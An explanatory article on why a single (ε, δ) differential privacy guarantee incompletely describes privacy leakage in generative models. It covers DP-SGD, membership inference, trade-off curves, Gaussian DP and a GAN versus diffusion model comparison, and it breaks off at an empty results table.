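# Privacy leakage in differentially private generative models, and why epsilon alone may not describe it

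## Differential privacy, generative models and membership inference

Differential privacy (DP) limits how far any one record can change the probability of a randomised algorithm's outputs. The limit is set by two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), which developers usually report as the measure of protection when they train a generative model on sensitive data. Two generators with the same ε and δ can still differ in how much an attacker learns from them. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of image generator on handwritten digits, both at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and then tried to identify the training images. Their attack on a diffusion model flagged 56% of the training images and 40% of other images. Their attack on a generative adversarial network (GAN) did hardly better than guessing, flagging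 57% of the training images and 56% of the others.

### The guarantee

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that are identical except for one record. Under the usual add-or-remove convention, one of them contains the record and the other lacks it. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

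Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a generative model, M is the whole training run and its outcome is the trained model. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits both increases and decreases in the probability of an outcome.

If ε = 1 and δ is ignored, adding one patient's record to the training data can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e¹, or about 2.72. For example, if training without the record has a 1% chance of producing a model that prints a particular phone number, training with it has between a 0.37% and a 2.72% chance. For likelier outcomes, applying the same limit to the opposite event gives a tighter bound. An outcome with a 50% chance can rise only to about 82%, because the chance that it doesn't happen can fall only to about 18%. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

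The term δ is added to this ceiling. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the ceiling of 2.72% rises by a thousandth of a percentage point. δ has to be small because an algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0. On a dataset of n records with δ = 1/n, that algorithm would expose one record per run on average, so developers usually set δ below 1/n. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, gives 1/n^1.1 as an example. It describes the formal guarantee as strong up to ε = 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak to non-existent beyond that.

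The guarantee holds in the worst case, even against an attacker who knows every other record and has large computing resources, and it assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. Its protection depends on the privacy unit, which is whatever counts as one record. If the unit is a single email, a secret that recurs in ten emails gets much weaker protection than a secret in one. If the unit is a user, the guarantee covers adding or removing all of that user's emails at once. A person may also span more than one unit, so someone with two accounts in a system with ε = 1 per account has an effective ε of about 2. Some authors define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of removing it, a convention that Ponomareva and colleagues count as roughly twice as strong at a given ε. Two models with the same ε therefore have the same guarantee only if δ, the unit and the convention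 also match.

Composition is one of two properties that make differential privacy usable for machine learning. When several private computations use the same data, their privacy losses accumulate. In the simplest version of the composition theorem, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values, so a hundred computations at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total ε for the same computations, about 5.9, but adds a further 10⁻⁵ to δ.

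The other property is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, stays private with the same ε and δ. This holds because, for any function g, g(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that g sends to S, and the inequality already covers every set of outputs. A private generator can therefore produce any number of synthetic records without increasing ε or δ. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) makes this point about reusing trained models in general.

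### One step of DP-SGD

The standard method for private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to reduce its error on a batch of examples, and takes a small step that way. DP-SGD changes what happens between the gradient and the step:

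1. Sample a batch by picking each of the N training examples independently with probability q, so that the batch has qN examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 0.3 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the expected batch size.
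5. Move the parameters against this noisy average by a distance that the learning rate sets.
6. Enter the privacy cost of the step in a running account.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that clipping comes before averaging, because its purpose is to bound each example's influence. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. Random sampling also greatly reduces the privacy loss per step, because a given record is absent from most batches.

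The account at the end of training gives ε for a chosen δ. Abadi and colleagues calculated ε for a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier composition theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their own method, the moments accountant, tracks the distribution of the privacy loss more closely and gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run. The reported ε is a proven upper bound, so a better proof can lower it without making the model any safer. These bounds have since become much tighter, at least for the worst case. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) treat the results of current numerical accountants as exact up to rounding.

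In DP-SGD, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and the noise multiplier σ together determine ε for a chosen δ. In the analysis by Abadi and colleagues, the noise needed for a given ε grows in proportion to q√T, so a run four times as long needs twice the noise. Many combinations of q, T and σ give the same ε.

The remaining settings do not enter the privacy accounting. The learning rate acts on a gradient that is already private, so the update is post-processing; *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* has the same structure, and *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) spells out the argument. The clipping length C cancels because the noise scales with it, which *Lap2* (2026) describes as a separation of clipping from accounting. The architecture and the loss function strongly affect the gradients, but the proof uses only the bound C on the length of each clipped gradient, so it would hold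 unchanged even if the gradients carried no information about the record.

These exclusions hold only when the code matches the proof. Some network components, such as batch normalisation, mix information between the examples in a batch, so clipping each example's gradient may no longer bound that example's influence. A more common problem is that most implementations shuffle the data and cycle through fixed-size batches, while the accounting assumes that each example is sampled independently. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the actual ε can then be up to four times the computed value.

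### What a generative model is, and what its owner releases

A generative model approximates the probability distribution of its training data, so sampling from it yields new records that resemble the real ones. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted images, and produces a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in stages. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Any of these models can memorise and reproduce particular training records, so synthetic data are not automatically private.

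*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks on GANs by how much of the model the attacker can access. The attacker with the most access has the full model, including the discriminator. This is unusual because developers normally discard the discriminator after training. More often, they publish the generator's weights. They may also keep the weights private and offer a query interface that lets users supply the random input and returns the generated image. The attacker with the least access sees only a set of synthetic samples and cannot choose the input.

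By post-processing, the ε proved for the trained model covers all these cases, and it also covers an attacker who sees the model after every training step. An attacker who has only synthetic images has far less information. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that attacks which extract training data by querying a language model become impossible if outsiders have no access to the model. A comparison of leakage at equal ε therefore also needs to give attackers equal access, or it will partly measure the difference in access.

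### The membership inference game

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, distinguished this kind of leakage from what a model reveals about people in general. For example, a model may reveal a correlation between visible traits and a genetic risk, which anyone can then apply to people whose data wasn't used in training. No useful model can prevent that. Membership inference measures only what the model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

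Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version by Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side, it picks a record at random from the training set. On the other, it draws a fresh record from the same population.
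3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker, who can also query the model and draw further records from the population.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer is right.

An attacker who guesses at random whether a record was in the training data is right half the time. Members and non-members should come from the same population. If the non-members were, say, photographs from a later year, an attacker could tell the two apart by dating the photographs, without using the model.

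Most attacks compute a score, a number that tends to differ between members and non-members, and classify a record as a member if its score falls on the member side of a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the record, because training lowers the loss specifically on training examples. For diffusion models, Sebag and colleagues used the model's error in removing noise from the image. For GANs, which have no such error, they used the discriminator's output, which measures how real it judges the image to be.

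A raw score is hard to interpret because some records are easy to fit whether or not the model trained on them. Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models to deal with this. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data and trains several models on it in the same way as the target, keeping track of which records went into each. The attacker then queries each shadow model with the records it was trained on and labels the outputs "in", then queries it with an equal number of other records and labels those outputs "out". Finally, the attacker trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of output and applies it to the target's outputs. The method reached a median accuracy of 94% against models that Google's prediction service had trained on 10,000 shopping records without differential privacy.

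Carlini and colleagues fitted the comparison to each record separately. Their likelihood ratio attack trains some shadow models with the record and some without, fits a Gaussian to the losses in each group, and compares how probable the target model's loss is under each Gaussian. Sebag and colleagues used a likelihood ratio of this kind to attack the diffusion model but a classifier trained on shadow-model scores to attack the GAN, so their two attacks differed in the decision rule as well as the score. Likelihood ratio attacks need many shadow models, and their results depend on how many the attacker can train. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) compared attacks limited to one or two shadow models. When false accusations had to be rare, the paper's own method found two to four times as many members as earlier methods did against the same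 target models. An attack's success rate is therefore evidence of the least that a model leaks, and a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

### Measuring an attack

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defined the attack advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An advantage of 0 means that the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means that it is always right.

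Suppose an attacker scores 100 members and 100 non-members, and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Loose | 90 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

At the middle threshold, the attacker correctly classifies 60 members and 60 non-members, an accuracy of 60%. When there are equal numbers of members and non-members, the advantage is twice the accuracy, minus one. At the strict threshold the advantage is smaller, but a flagged record is more likely to be a member, since 20 of the 25 flagged records are. With so few records, chance also affects the result. An attacker who flipped a coin for each of the 200 would typically get an advantage of about 0.07, positive or negative.

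The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Connecting the three points in the table and the plot's corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.64.

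On this measure, the attacks by Sebag and colleagues had an advantage of 0.16 on the diffusion model and 0.01 on the GAN. Both figures are far below the maximum that ε = 10 allows, so the difference between the models is consistent with the privacy guarantee.

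## What a single (ε, δ) pair leaves open

### The ceiling on attack advantage

The definition of differential privacy limits the advantage of every membership inference attack, whatever its method, and the limit takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one record and all the other training data. Let S be the set of training outcomes for which the attacker answers "member". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of S when the record is in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of S when the record is absent. The definition then gives

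TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also covers the outcomes outside S, for which the attacker answers "non-member". Swapping the two datasets gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives the limit on the advantage:

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Yeom and colleagues earlier proved a limit of e^ε − 1 for algorithms with δ = 0. At ε = 0.1, that limit is about twice the one given by the formula above, and above ε ≈ 0.69 it exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) pointed out this weakness and derived a separate limit for each false positive rate, which also covers algorithms with δ > 0. The formula above is the highest of those limits. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) presents the formula as a theorem and notes that it is tight, meaning that an attack can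 reach the limit for some private algorithms.

Randomised response is one such algorithm. In its simplest form, it answers the question "is this record present?" correctly with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and wrongly otherwise. At ε = 1, an attacker who repeats the answer has a true positive rate of 73.1%, a false positive rate of 26.9% and an advantage of 0.46, which equals the limit.

The table gives the limit at four values of ε, along with the highest true positive rate that the same two inequalities allow at a false positive rate of 1%. A δ of 10⁻⁵ is too small to change the digits shown.

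| ε | Highest advantage | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | over 99.99% |

An (ε, δ) pair gives an upper bound on privacy leakage, but it is a poor estimate of the actual leakage. An algorithm that ignores its training data satisfies the definition at ε = 10, and no attack on it does better than guessing. A form of randomised response that reveals membership correctly 99.995% of the time also satisfies the definition at ε = 10. The bound is informative when ε is small, but at the values developers often use for generative models, it rules out almost nothing.

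### The trade-off function and the privacy profile

The ceilings in the table assume that only (ε, δ) is known about the algorithm. For DP-SGD, an accountant can compute much more. The fullest description is the trade-off function f. For each false positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false negative rate that any attack can achieve on the neighbouring datasets that are easiest to tell apart. The false negative rate is the share of members that the attack misses, or 1 − TPR.

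If the output carried no information about the record, f(α) would equal the diagonal 1 − α. An attacker who flagged 10% of non-members would also flag 10% of members and miss the other 90%. Leakage lowers the curve towards the corner where both error rates are zero. The attacker's greatest possible advantage is the largest vertical gap between the diagonal and the curve.

A single (ε, δ) pair tells a reader only that the curve lies on or above two straight lines:

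f(α) ≥ max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}.

The lines meet where the two error rates are equal, at about 27% for ε = 1 and about 0.005% for ε = 10. At ε = 10, the meeting point is so close to zero error that the lines barely constrain where the real curve lies.

Most private algorithms satisfy many (ε, δ) pairs, because a larger δ allows a smaller ε. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, list such pairs for a Gaussian mechanism, an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to a computed result. Its ε is 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 4.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The privacy profile δ(ε) describes all of these pairs by giving the smallest valid δ for each ε.

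Each pair in the profile gives two lines, and the highest of all these lines at each false positive rate is exactly the trade-off function. Gomez and colleagues use this theorem to turn an accountant's output into limits on attacks. The profile can also be recovered from the trade-off function, and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) states that the correspondence is one-to-one. A single reported pair is therefore one point on the profile, and it gives one line, along with its mirror image, that the trade-off curve cannot fall below.

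The greatest attack advantage is another point on the profile. At ε = 0 the first inequality becomes TPR ≤ FPR + δ, so the smallest δ that satisfies it for every attack is the largest difference between the two rates that any attack can achieve. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) states this identity in a lemma. A developer who reports ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ and one who reports the greatest advantage are therefore reporting different points on the same curve. At the usual tiny δ, the reported ε depends on the rarest and most revealing outcomes of training, while the advantage depends mostly on ordinary ones.

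Mironov (2017) warned in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that any single point on the Gaussian mechanism's (ε, δ) curve leaves out important information, including the kind of failure that δ permits. He compared two algorithms that both satisfy a given ε with probability 1 − δ. In one, privacy weakens gradually over the remaining probability δ: ε is somewhat larger with probability δ/2, larger still with probability δ/4, and so on. The other completely exposes the record's membership with probability δ. The same (ε, δ) pair describes both algorithms, although only the first always leaves some deniability.

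According to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), the custom is still to report ε at one small δ.

### Gaussian differential privacy

A whole curve is awkward to print in a model's documentation. Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, replaces it with one number whenever the curve has roughly the right shape. An algorithm satisfies μ-GDP if detecting membership from its output is at least as hard as the following task. Someone draws a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of either 0 or μ, and the attacker has to decide which mean it was. The corresponding trade-off function is

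f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When μ = 0 the two distributions are identical and the attacker can only guess.

The attacker's best strategy is to answer "member" when the number exceeds a threshold. A threshold halfway between the means gives the largest advantage, 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. With μ = 1, for example, the attacker flags 69% of members and 31% of non-members, an advantage of 0.38. The privacy profile also has a closed form:

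δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

At ε = 0, this formula gives the greatest advantage. Under composition, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values, so a hundred computations at μ = 0.1 have a total μ of 1.

For such an algorithm with μ = 2 and ε = 10, the formula gives δ = Φ(−4) − e¹⁰·Φ(−6), which is about 0.0000317 − 0.0000217, or almost exactly 10⁻⁵. The pair (10, 10⁻⁵) therefore corresponds to μ ≈ 2.00 and a greatest advantage of 0.68, compared with the maximum of 0.9999 implied by the pair alone. At ε = 1 and the same δ, μ is about 0.27 and the greatest advantage is about 0.11, compared with 0.46 from the pair alone.

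| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | Highest advantage from the pair alone | Highest advantage on the Gaussian curve | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1%, Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.987 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.9999 | 0.68 | 37% |

The two advantage columns differ so much because strong evidence is rare on the Gaussian curve. With μ = 2, a typical draw for a member is 2, which is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. Evidence as strong as e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 to 1 requires a draw of 6 or more, which happens for about three members in 100,000. Those few cases determine ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ but hardly affect the advantage.

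The Gaussian columns hold only if someone has shown that the algorithm's curve is no worse than the Gaussian one, and the pair (10, 10⁻⁵) does not establish this by itself. Even when a limit on the advantage is correct, an attacker can still identify some members confidently. In the tables by Kulynych and Honkela, μ = 1 permits an attack that flags members 18 times as often as non-members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

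### The proposal to report μ

Gomez and colleagues, in a position paper accepted at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), proposed that developers report μ instead of ε at a fixed δ. Their main example is an image classifier with settings that De and colleagues published in 2022. It had a noise multiplier of 9.4, a sampling rate of about 0.33 and 2,000 steps, which give ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Although the training run and its actual privacy are the same however they are reported, the pair alone implies that an attack with a 10% false positive rate could flag nearly 100% of the members of the training set, while the full trade-off curve implies that it could flag at most 61%.

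The procedure has three steps, which take seconds on an ordinary computer:

1. Compute the trade-off curve of the training run with a numerical accountant.
2. Find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies on or below the computed curve at every false positive rate. This μ is a valid guarantee even if the fit is poor.
3. Measure the fit by finding how far the computed curve would have to move, by the same amount left and down, to lie on or below the Gaussian curve. This distance is the regret.

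Gomez and colleagues treat μ as an essentially complete description if its regret is under 0.01, because it then overstates the greatest advantage by at most 2 percentage points. For the example run, the best μ is 1.57, with a regret of about 0.001. A table in the same paper prints 1.3 for this run, but only 1.57 agrees with the 61% figure. The run's (ε, δ) pair has a regret of 0.217. Their rule of thumb is that DP-SGD has a regret under 0.01 whenever the noise multiplier is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps. The threshold is an absolute margin, so it is a weaker check at very low false positive rates, where the true positive rates are also small. For the runs they plotted on logarithmic scales, the two curves stayed close at those rates too.

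μ also allows comparisons between models whose developers chose different values of δ, as they tend to when their datasets differ in size. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, and one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, so the first is more private despite its larger ε.

The method has limits. If an algorithm has been proved to satisfy only a single (ε, δ) pair with δ > 0, it may have no finite μ. For example, an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ has none, because identification is never certain under a Gaussian curve with finite μ. When the only known guarantee is a single ε with δ = 0, a finite μ exists but can fit badly. For randomised response, the regret was 0.058 and the Gaussian curve greatly overstated the risk at low false positive rates. Some other private methods, including the noisy voting in the training framework PATE, have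 no general analysis that yields a tight μ. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues advise developers to publish the tightest guarantee they have, such as a table of the profile, alongside ε.

Gaussian DP also had a poor reputation because earlier work used approximations of μ that become exact only as the number of steps goes to infinity. For real training runs, these could make an algorithm look safer than it was. The new proposal derives μ from a computed curve, and this μ never understates the privacy loss.

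Two later papers have taken up the proposal. Existing policy guidance uses ε, so a regulator who wanted to limit μ would need to convert from ε. Kulynych and Honkela matched Gaussian guarantees to guarantees with δ = 0 by several measures of attack success. They recommended μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule, or μ ≈ ε/3 where very rare events don't matter.

*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smallest valid μ can be loose for algorithms with other kinds of noise. If one mechanism adds Laplace noise and another adds Gaussian noise of equal variance, comparing their μ values can rank their privacy in the wrong order at a given false positive rate. Converting both to a single (ε, δ) pair can do the same. The paper proposes choosing a false positive rate and reporting the ε that, with δ = 0, would put the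 same limit on the true positive rate.

They applied it to the 2020 US Census, whose redistricting data had a published guarantee of ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. That pair permits attacks with a true positive rate close to 100% at a false positive rate of 1%. The Census Bureau had derived the pair from a much stronger guarantee, which limits the true positive rate to about 70% at the same false positive rate, as ε = 4.25 with δ = 0 would. The equivalent ε is 2.94 at a false positive rate of 5% and 3.18 at 10%, so this method also needs several numbers to describe the curve. The objection to μ matters less for long DP-SGD runs with plenty of noise, because the regret is already close to zero.

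Researchers have also begun to use the Gaussian description for generative models. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) uses it for diffusion models because each denoising step already involves Gaussian noise.

### Runs with the same ε and different risks

The information that a single (ε, δ) pair omits matters because training runs with the same pair can have noticeably different privacy curves. The difference matters most for attacks that try to recover the record itself.

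*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) studies an attacker who knows every training record except one and has narrowed that one down to ten equally likely candidates, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The attacker also sees the noisy gradient from every training step. The attack subtracts the known records' contributions from each noisy gradient and picks the candidate whose gradient best matches what remains. When each step uses only a sample of the data, the unknown record is absent from many steps, so the attack scores each candidate on the steps where the match is closest.

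In one experiment, researchers trained handwritten-digit classifiers for 100 steps at different sampling rates, adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a sampling rate of 0.01, they proved that no attack could succeed more than about 20% of the time, and their own attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At a sampling rate of 0.99, the upper bound was about 35% and the attack reached about 32%. Since the attack came close to the bound in both settings, the change in the bound reflects a real change in risk.

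The size and direction of this effect follow from the trade-off function. The upper bound on reconstruction is the highest true positive rate that function allows at a false positive rate equal to the chance of guessing right, here 10%. At a sampling rate of 1, every record enters every step, and DP-SGD's trade-off curve is exactly Gaussian. For ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the curve's parameter μ is about 0.92. The resulting limit is 36%, in line with the bound near full sampling, whereas the limit from the (ε, δ) pair alone is 98%.

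With a sampling rate of 0.01, a record has a 37% chance of missing all 100 batches, in which case the gradients contain no trace of it. When it does appear, it is more exposed because the noise is lower. The runs where it appears account for the rare, highly revealing outcomes that determine ε, so two runs can match on those outcomes and still differ on typical ones.

The attacker in this experiment had far more access than the user of a published generator. Hayes and colleagues note that an earlier attack, which used only the final model, failed to reconstruct training images correctly at any reasonable privacy setting. The proved bounds also apply to that weaker attacker, but are probably far from what it can achieve.

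In 2024, Kaissis and colleagues quantified this comparison with the Δ-divergence. It is the smallest shift, left and down by the same amount, that puts the first algorithm's trade-off curve on or below the second's everywhere. If a developer switches from the first algorithm to the second, the Δ-divergence is the largest drop in an attacker's probability of error, across all prior beliefs the attacker might hold about whether the record is in the data. Gomez and colleagues later used the same quantity as their regret.

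The measure can give different values depending on which algorithm is chosen over the other, which matters when two curves cross and neither algorithm is safer against every attacker. For one pairing of Laplace and Gaussian noise, Kaissis and colleagues found that choosing the Laplace mechanism could lower the attacker's error by at most 0.005, while choosing the Gaussian one could lower it by up to 0.034, so a cautious developer would pick the Laplace mechanism.

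They then re-examined seven training runs by De and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. All seven had ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and the same sampling rate, but differed in the noise multiplier and the number of steps. De and colleagues had found that a noise multiplier of 3 gave the highest accuracy. The Δ-divergence, measured from the run with a multiplier of 2, rose steadily with the noise. The runs with multipliers above 3 were therefore both less accurate and riskier than the run at 3, even though more noise sounds safer and the reported guarantee was identical.

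In a wider calculation, Kaissis and colleagues started from a run with a sampling rate of 0.01, 500 steps and a noise multiplier of 0.54. They raised the sampling rate to up to 0.9 and the number of steps to up to 1,500, adding enough noise to stay at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The greatest excess vulnerability was about 0.12, so an attacker's probability of error could fall by up to 12 percentage points. The greatest advantage can rise by at most twice that, or 0.24. The sampling rate had more effect than the number of steps. Large batches and long training, which are standard advice for accurate private models, were the riskiest combination. These figures are calculated for the best possible attack, and no one attacked the models. When Kaissis and colleagues applied the measure to the settings of Hayes and colleagues, however, the bound on reconstruction rose almost linearly with the Δ-divergence,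 by about 15 percentage points in all.

*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which this effect undermines a promise to individuals. Under individual differential privacy, each contributor chooses a personal ε. One popular method adds the same noise for everyone and samples the records of people who chose a smaller ε less often. It also keeps the average batch size fixed, so when many people choose a small ε, it samples the remaining records more often and adjusts the noise to match. Everyone still receives the (ε, δ) they asked for, but the rest of each person's privacy curve depends on what the others chose.

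Kaiser and colleagues calculated that, for contributors with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹², an attacker's greatest advantage could lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.4, depending on other contributors' privacy budgets. The example assumed 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data. In likelihood ratio attacks, records became easier to identify as the share of contributors with stricter budgets grew. This trend was significant in nine of ten experimental settings; the exception was one of two experiments on handwritten digits. The trend was about ten times smaller with a control method that adjusts each record's clipping length but not its sampling rate, which makes the theoretical curve independent of other contributors' choices.

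The size of the measured effect may not be typical, because Kaiser and colleagues chose a very small δ to make the effect easier to detect. Their remedy is to add a third number to each person's guarantee, a maximum Δ-divergence from the curve the person would have had if everyone had chosen the same budget.

### An incomplete guarantee and a poor predictor

A single (ε, δ) pair is an incomplete guarantee. Algorithms with the same pair can have different trade-off curves, and so different limits on what the best attack can do. This is a theorem, so it needs no experimental support and a better attack could not overturn it.

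The other claim is that the (ε, δ) pair predicts measured leakage poorly. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the model, the data, the attack and the attacker's access. A full trade-off curve might also predict measured leakage poorly, because it describes the best attack on the worst-case neighbouring datasets, and real attackers rarely have either. Audits of private training try to measure the gap between this worst case and the leakage that actual attacks achieve.

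The privacy accounting for DP-SGD does not depend on the model's architecture. A GAN and a diffusion model trained with the same sampling rate, number of steps and noise multiplier get the same (ε, δ) curve and the same μ, so any difference in their leakage would have to come from something the accounting does not include. If the two models share only one (ε, δ) pair, their curves may differ, and comparing their leakage then mixes the effect of architecture with that of the training settings.

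## GANs and diffusion models trained with the same budget

### Private training of a GAN

A GAN has two networks, and only the discriminator takes real images as input. Developers therefore apply DP-SGD to the discriminator alone. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The generator turns random noise into a batch of fake images.
2. The discriminator gives each real and fake image a score, called a logit, which should be high for real images and low for fakes. DP-SGD then updates the discriminator.
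3. The generator makes new fakes and the discriminator scores them. The generator's parameters then move in the direction that would raise those scores.

The third step uses no real images. The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, which is already private. The generator's updates therefore count as post-processing and add no privacy loss, so the finished generator has the same ε and δ as the discriminator.

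The noise makes GANs harder to train because a noisy discriminator is bad at spotting fakes and so guides the generator poorly. In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) dealt with this by updating the discriminator more often. Their fixed schedule uses a set number of discriminator updates per generator update, while their adaptive schedule changes that number during training, depending on how accurately the discriminator recognises fakes.

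### Private training of a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, the same network, called the denoiser, trains on real images and generates new ones. The developer releases the denoiser, so they have to apply DP-SGD to it directly.

For each training image, the code picks a random noise level s, adds Gaussian noise of that strength, and measures the error in the denoiser's prediction of the added noise. This error depends heavily on the noise level and the noise pattern drawn. Ordinary training averages out this variation over very many steps, but in private training every step uses some of the privacy budget.

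Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, introduced a remedy called noise multiplicity. The code makes K noisy copies of each image, each with its own noise level and pattern, and averages their losses:

loss(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ λ(sₖ) · ‖predicted noiseₖ − added noiseₖ‖²

The factor λ weights each noise level. The code then computes one gradient from this average and clips it to length C. Each image contributes one vector of length at most C, however large K is, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. If the code clipped K gradients separately and added them, one image could change the sum by up to KC, and the same guarantee would need K times as much noise.

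A larger K takes more computing time, but the variance from the random choice of noise falls in proportion to 1/K. On handwritten digits at ε = 1, raising K from 1 to 32 improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 76.9 to 34.8, after which the gains levelled off. FID is the usual measure of image quality, and lower is better. It is computed by passing real and generated images through a pretrained image classifier, fitting a Gaussian to the internal features of each set, and measuring the distance between the two Gaussians.

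Developers have good reason to prefer diffusion models under differential privacy. Dockhorn and colleagues argued that predicting noise is a simple regression task, which tolerates gradient clipping and added noise better than the adversarial training of two networks. Their best models had an FID of 5.0 at ε = 10 and 23.4 at ε = 1, compared with 13.0 and 56.2 for the private GAN of Bie, Kamath and Zhang.

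### The experiment on handwritten digits

Neither of those papers included attacks on its models, but Sebag and colleagues built and attacked both kinds of generator. They split MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained the target models on part of one half and held back the rest as non-members. They trained 20 shadow models on the other half, each on a different random split, with the same architecture and procedure as the target.

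The comparison covered ε = 10, 5 and 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, as well as training without differential privacy (ε = ∞). The diffusion models used K = 32. The private GANs had two versions, one for each training schedule. The attack on the GANs applied a trained classifier to the discriminator's logits, and the attack on the diffusion models applied a likelihood ratio to the denoising loss.

The table gives the results, with the advantage worked out from the published true and false positive rates.

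| ε | Model | Advantage | AUC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
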